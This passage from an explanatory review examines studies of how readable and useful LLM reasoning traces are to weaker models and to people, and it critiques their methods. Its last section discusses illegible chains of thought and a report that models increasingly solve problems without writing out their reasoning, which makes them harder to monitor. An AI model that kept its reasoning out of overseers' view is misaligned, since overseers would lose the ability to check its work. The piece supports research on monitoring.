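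evenness = −(sum of h × log h over all portions) / log(number of portions)

Here h is the share of problems that the weaker model first gets right at a given portion. With five portions, evenness is 1 if each accounts for a fifth of the problems, 0.43 if two account for half each, and 0 if one accounts for all of them.

Roytburg and colleagues had 12 open models attempt the same 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic, which produced 84,396 traces. They scored only the traces that led to the right answer. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, which solved about a fifth of the mathematics problems without help. On the mathematics problems, traces by Kimi K2 Thinking had a transfer utility of 0.60, compared with 0.35 for those by GPT-OSS 120B.

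Across the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, so the models that solved more problems tended to write traces that helped the weaker models less. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models ranked lowest fits GPT-OSS 120B, which was first for accuracy and 11th for transfer utility. It doesn't fit Kimi K2, which was third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, or DeepSeek R1, which was fourth for accuracy and third for transfer utility. The paper's overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17.

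The choice of problems may also have affected the result. According to the paper's main text, the researchers used only problems that all 12 models had solved, but according to its appendix, they scored each model on every problem it had solved. If the appendix is right, the more accurate models were scored on more hard problems, where a weaker model is likely to fail however clear the trace is. That alone could produce a negative correlation.

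Longer traces tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly to be expected if they spell out more steps. Adjusting for length changed the ranking only moderately, and the ranking also stayed similar when the researchers excluded every portion that already contained the right answer.

### From a small model to a person

A person who cannot solve a problem may get stuck at the same missing step as a small model, so transfer utility could be informative about human readers. Roytburg and colleagues leave testing this with people to future work. They found that the ranking of the 12 models hardly changed when they used a different weak model, but small models may produce similar rankings because they share traits that people don't have.

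Repetition probably affects small models and people differently. Kimi K2 ranked first for transfer utility but 11th for avoiding redundancy and 10th for brevity. A small model can read the same point five times without trouble, while a person may lose patience or lose track of the argument. A small model can also continue a half-finished calculation without understanding its purpose.

The two kinds of reader also differ in background knowledge. The researchers asked small models to judge whether complete traces, some containing errors, were correct. On mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini reported an error, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the errors). On the science questions, no such relationship remained once they accounted for length. They suggest that the small models knew too little science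 to check the facts. A chemist reading the same trace would know the facts, while a layperson might know fewer of them than the small models.

A direct test would be to give people portions of a trace and have them finish the problem. This would be a teaching test like those that use the Island Game, with the trace as the lesson.

### How people rate reasoning traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of text. The questions were about which events in someone's life overlapped in time, and readers could answer them from a short list of facts. Each participant saw five questions with answers and one kind of text:

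- DeepSeek R1's own traces
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer
- short traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts

Twenty-five people rated each kind from 1 to 5. The paper calls the results medians, but most of them could not be medians of whole-number ratings, so they are probably averages.

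| Statement or question | R1's trace | Summary | Later explanation | Built by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

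People found R1's traces hard work to read even on simple questions, although the LLM judge used by Emmons and colleagues gave R1 at least 97.8% for legibility. These results are compatible because the judge was told not to penalise length or wrong turns as long as a person could follow the text, whereas the human readers also reported how much effort reading took.

Bhambri and colleagues count the statements about gaps and facts as measures of faithfulness, but neither is about what caused the model's output. People also rated the program's traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion. No model wrote those traces, so the rating cannot reflect insight into a model's reasoning.

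The researchers also trained four small language models on each kind of text. R1's traces produced the most accurate model for three of the four, while the program's traces, which people liked best, were among the least useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for users.

The second half of that advice has less support. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged R1's answers as accurately with its traces as with any other explanation. The questions about overlapping events also needed only one or two facts, which favours short texts. A 100-word summary of a long proof would be easier to read than the proof but would leave out most of the steps a reader would need to check.

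### Seeing which sentence led to which

Someone may understand every sentence of a trace and still be wrong about how the model used it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and checked whether the later sentence's meaning had changed. A changed meaning showed that the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

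Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences the target depended on. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if the correct earlier sentence were removed. They were correct 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help. The most popular answer was correct on only about 40% of the questions.

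Participants did better with R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 result is below chance, which suggests that people had a consistent but wrong idea of how Qwen3's traces worked.

One of the paper's examples shows what this idea may have been. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence it depends on is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts to write about what it should find first. Most readers would probably choose the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it makes no difference, presumably because the model can still read the length in the problem itself.

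The experiment therefore measures which words prompt the model to write a particular sentence next, not which facts support that sentence. A reader who picked the restated problem would still have understood the argument. Levy and colleagues are right that people cannot tell what caused each sentence by reading the trace, but their results provide much less evidence about whether people can follow the reasoning or find a mistake in it. The problems were also very easy for both models, so the models may hardly have needed these traces. Emmons and colleagues scored only hard problems for this reason.

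### Unreadable and unwritten reasoning

Some traces are much harder to read than any of these. A comment in a LessWrong forum discussion, *the unintelligibility is ours*, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private shorthand, since it repeats a word for no obvious reason. They think the model's style drifted because nothing in its training encouraged it to keep writing like a person. One phrase cannot show how common such text is. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) uses an LLM judge to search for meaningless passages more systematically.

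The published scores may miss the worst cases because outside researchers cannot see many commercial models' reasoning traces. Roytburg and colleagues left out models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that provide only summaries of their reasoning. A summary may be easy to read because someone designed it to be, even if the full trace is hard to follow.

A model may also write clearly but leave out the reasoning that mattered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

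A high coverage score is weaker evidence about how a model found its answer if the model could have solved the problem without a trace. Emmons and colleagues chose problems that were hard for the models of 2025, assuming that a model would need a trace to solve them. If a newer model doesn't need one, its trace may contain every step a reader needs and still have played little part in producing the answer. Researchers could check by having the model answer each problem without a trace, then scoring coverage only on the problems it failed. They would have to repeat this for every new model, and fewer problems would be usable as models improved.
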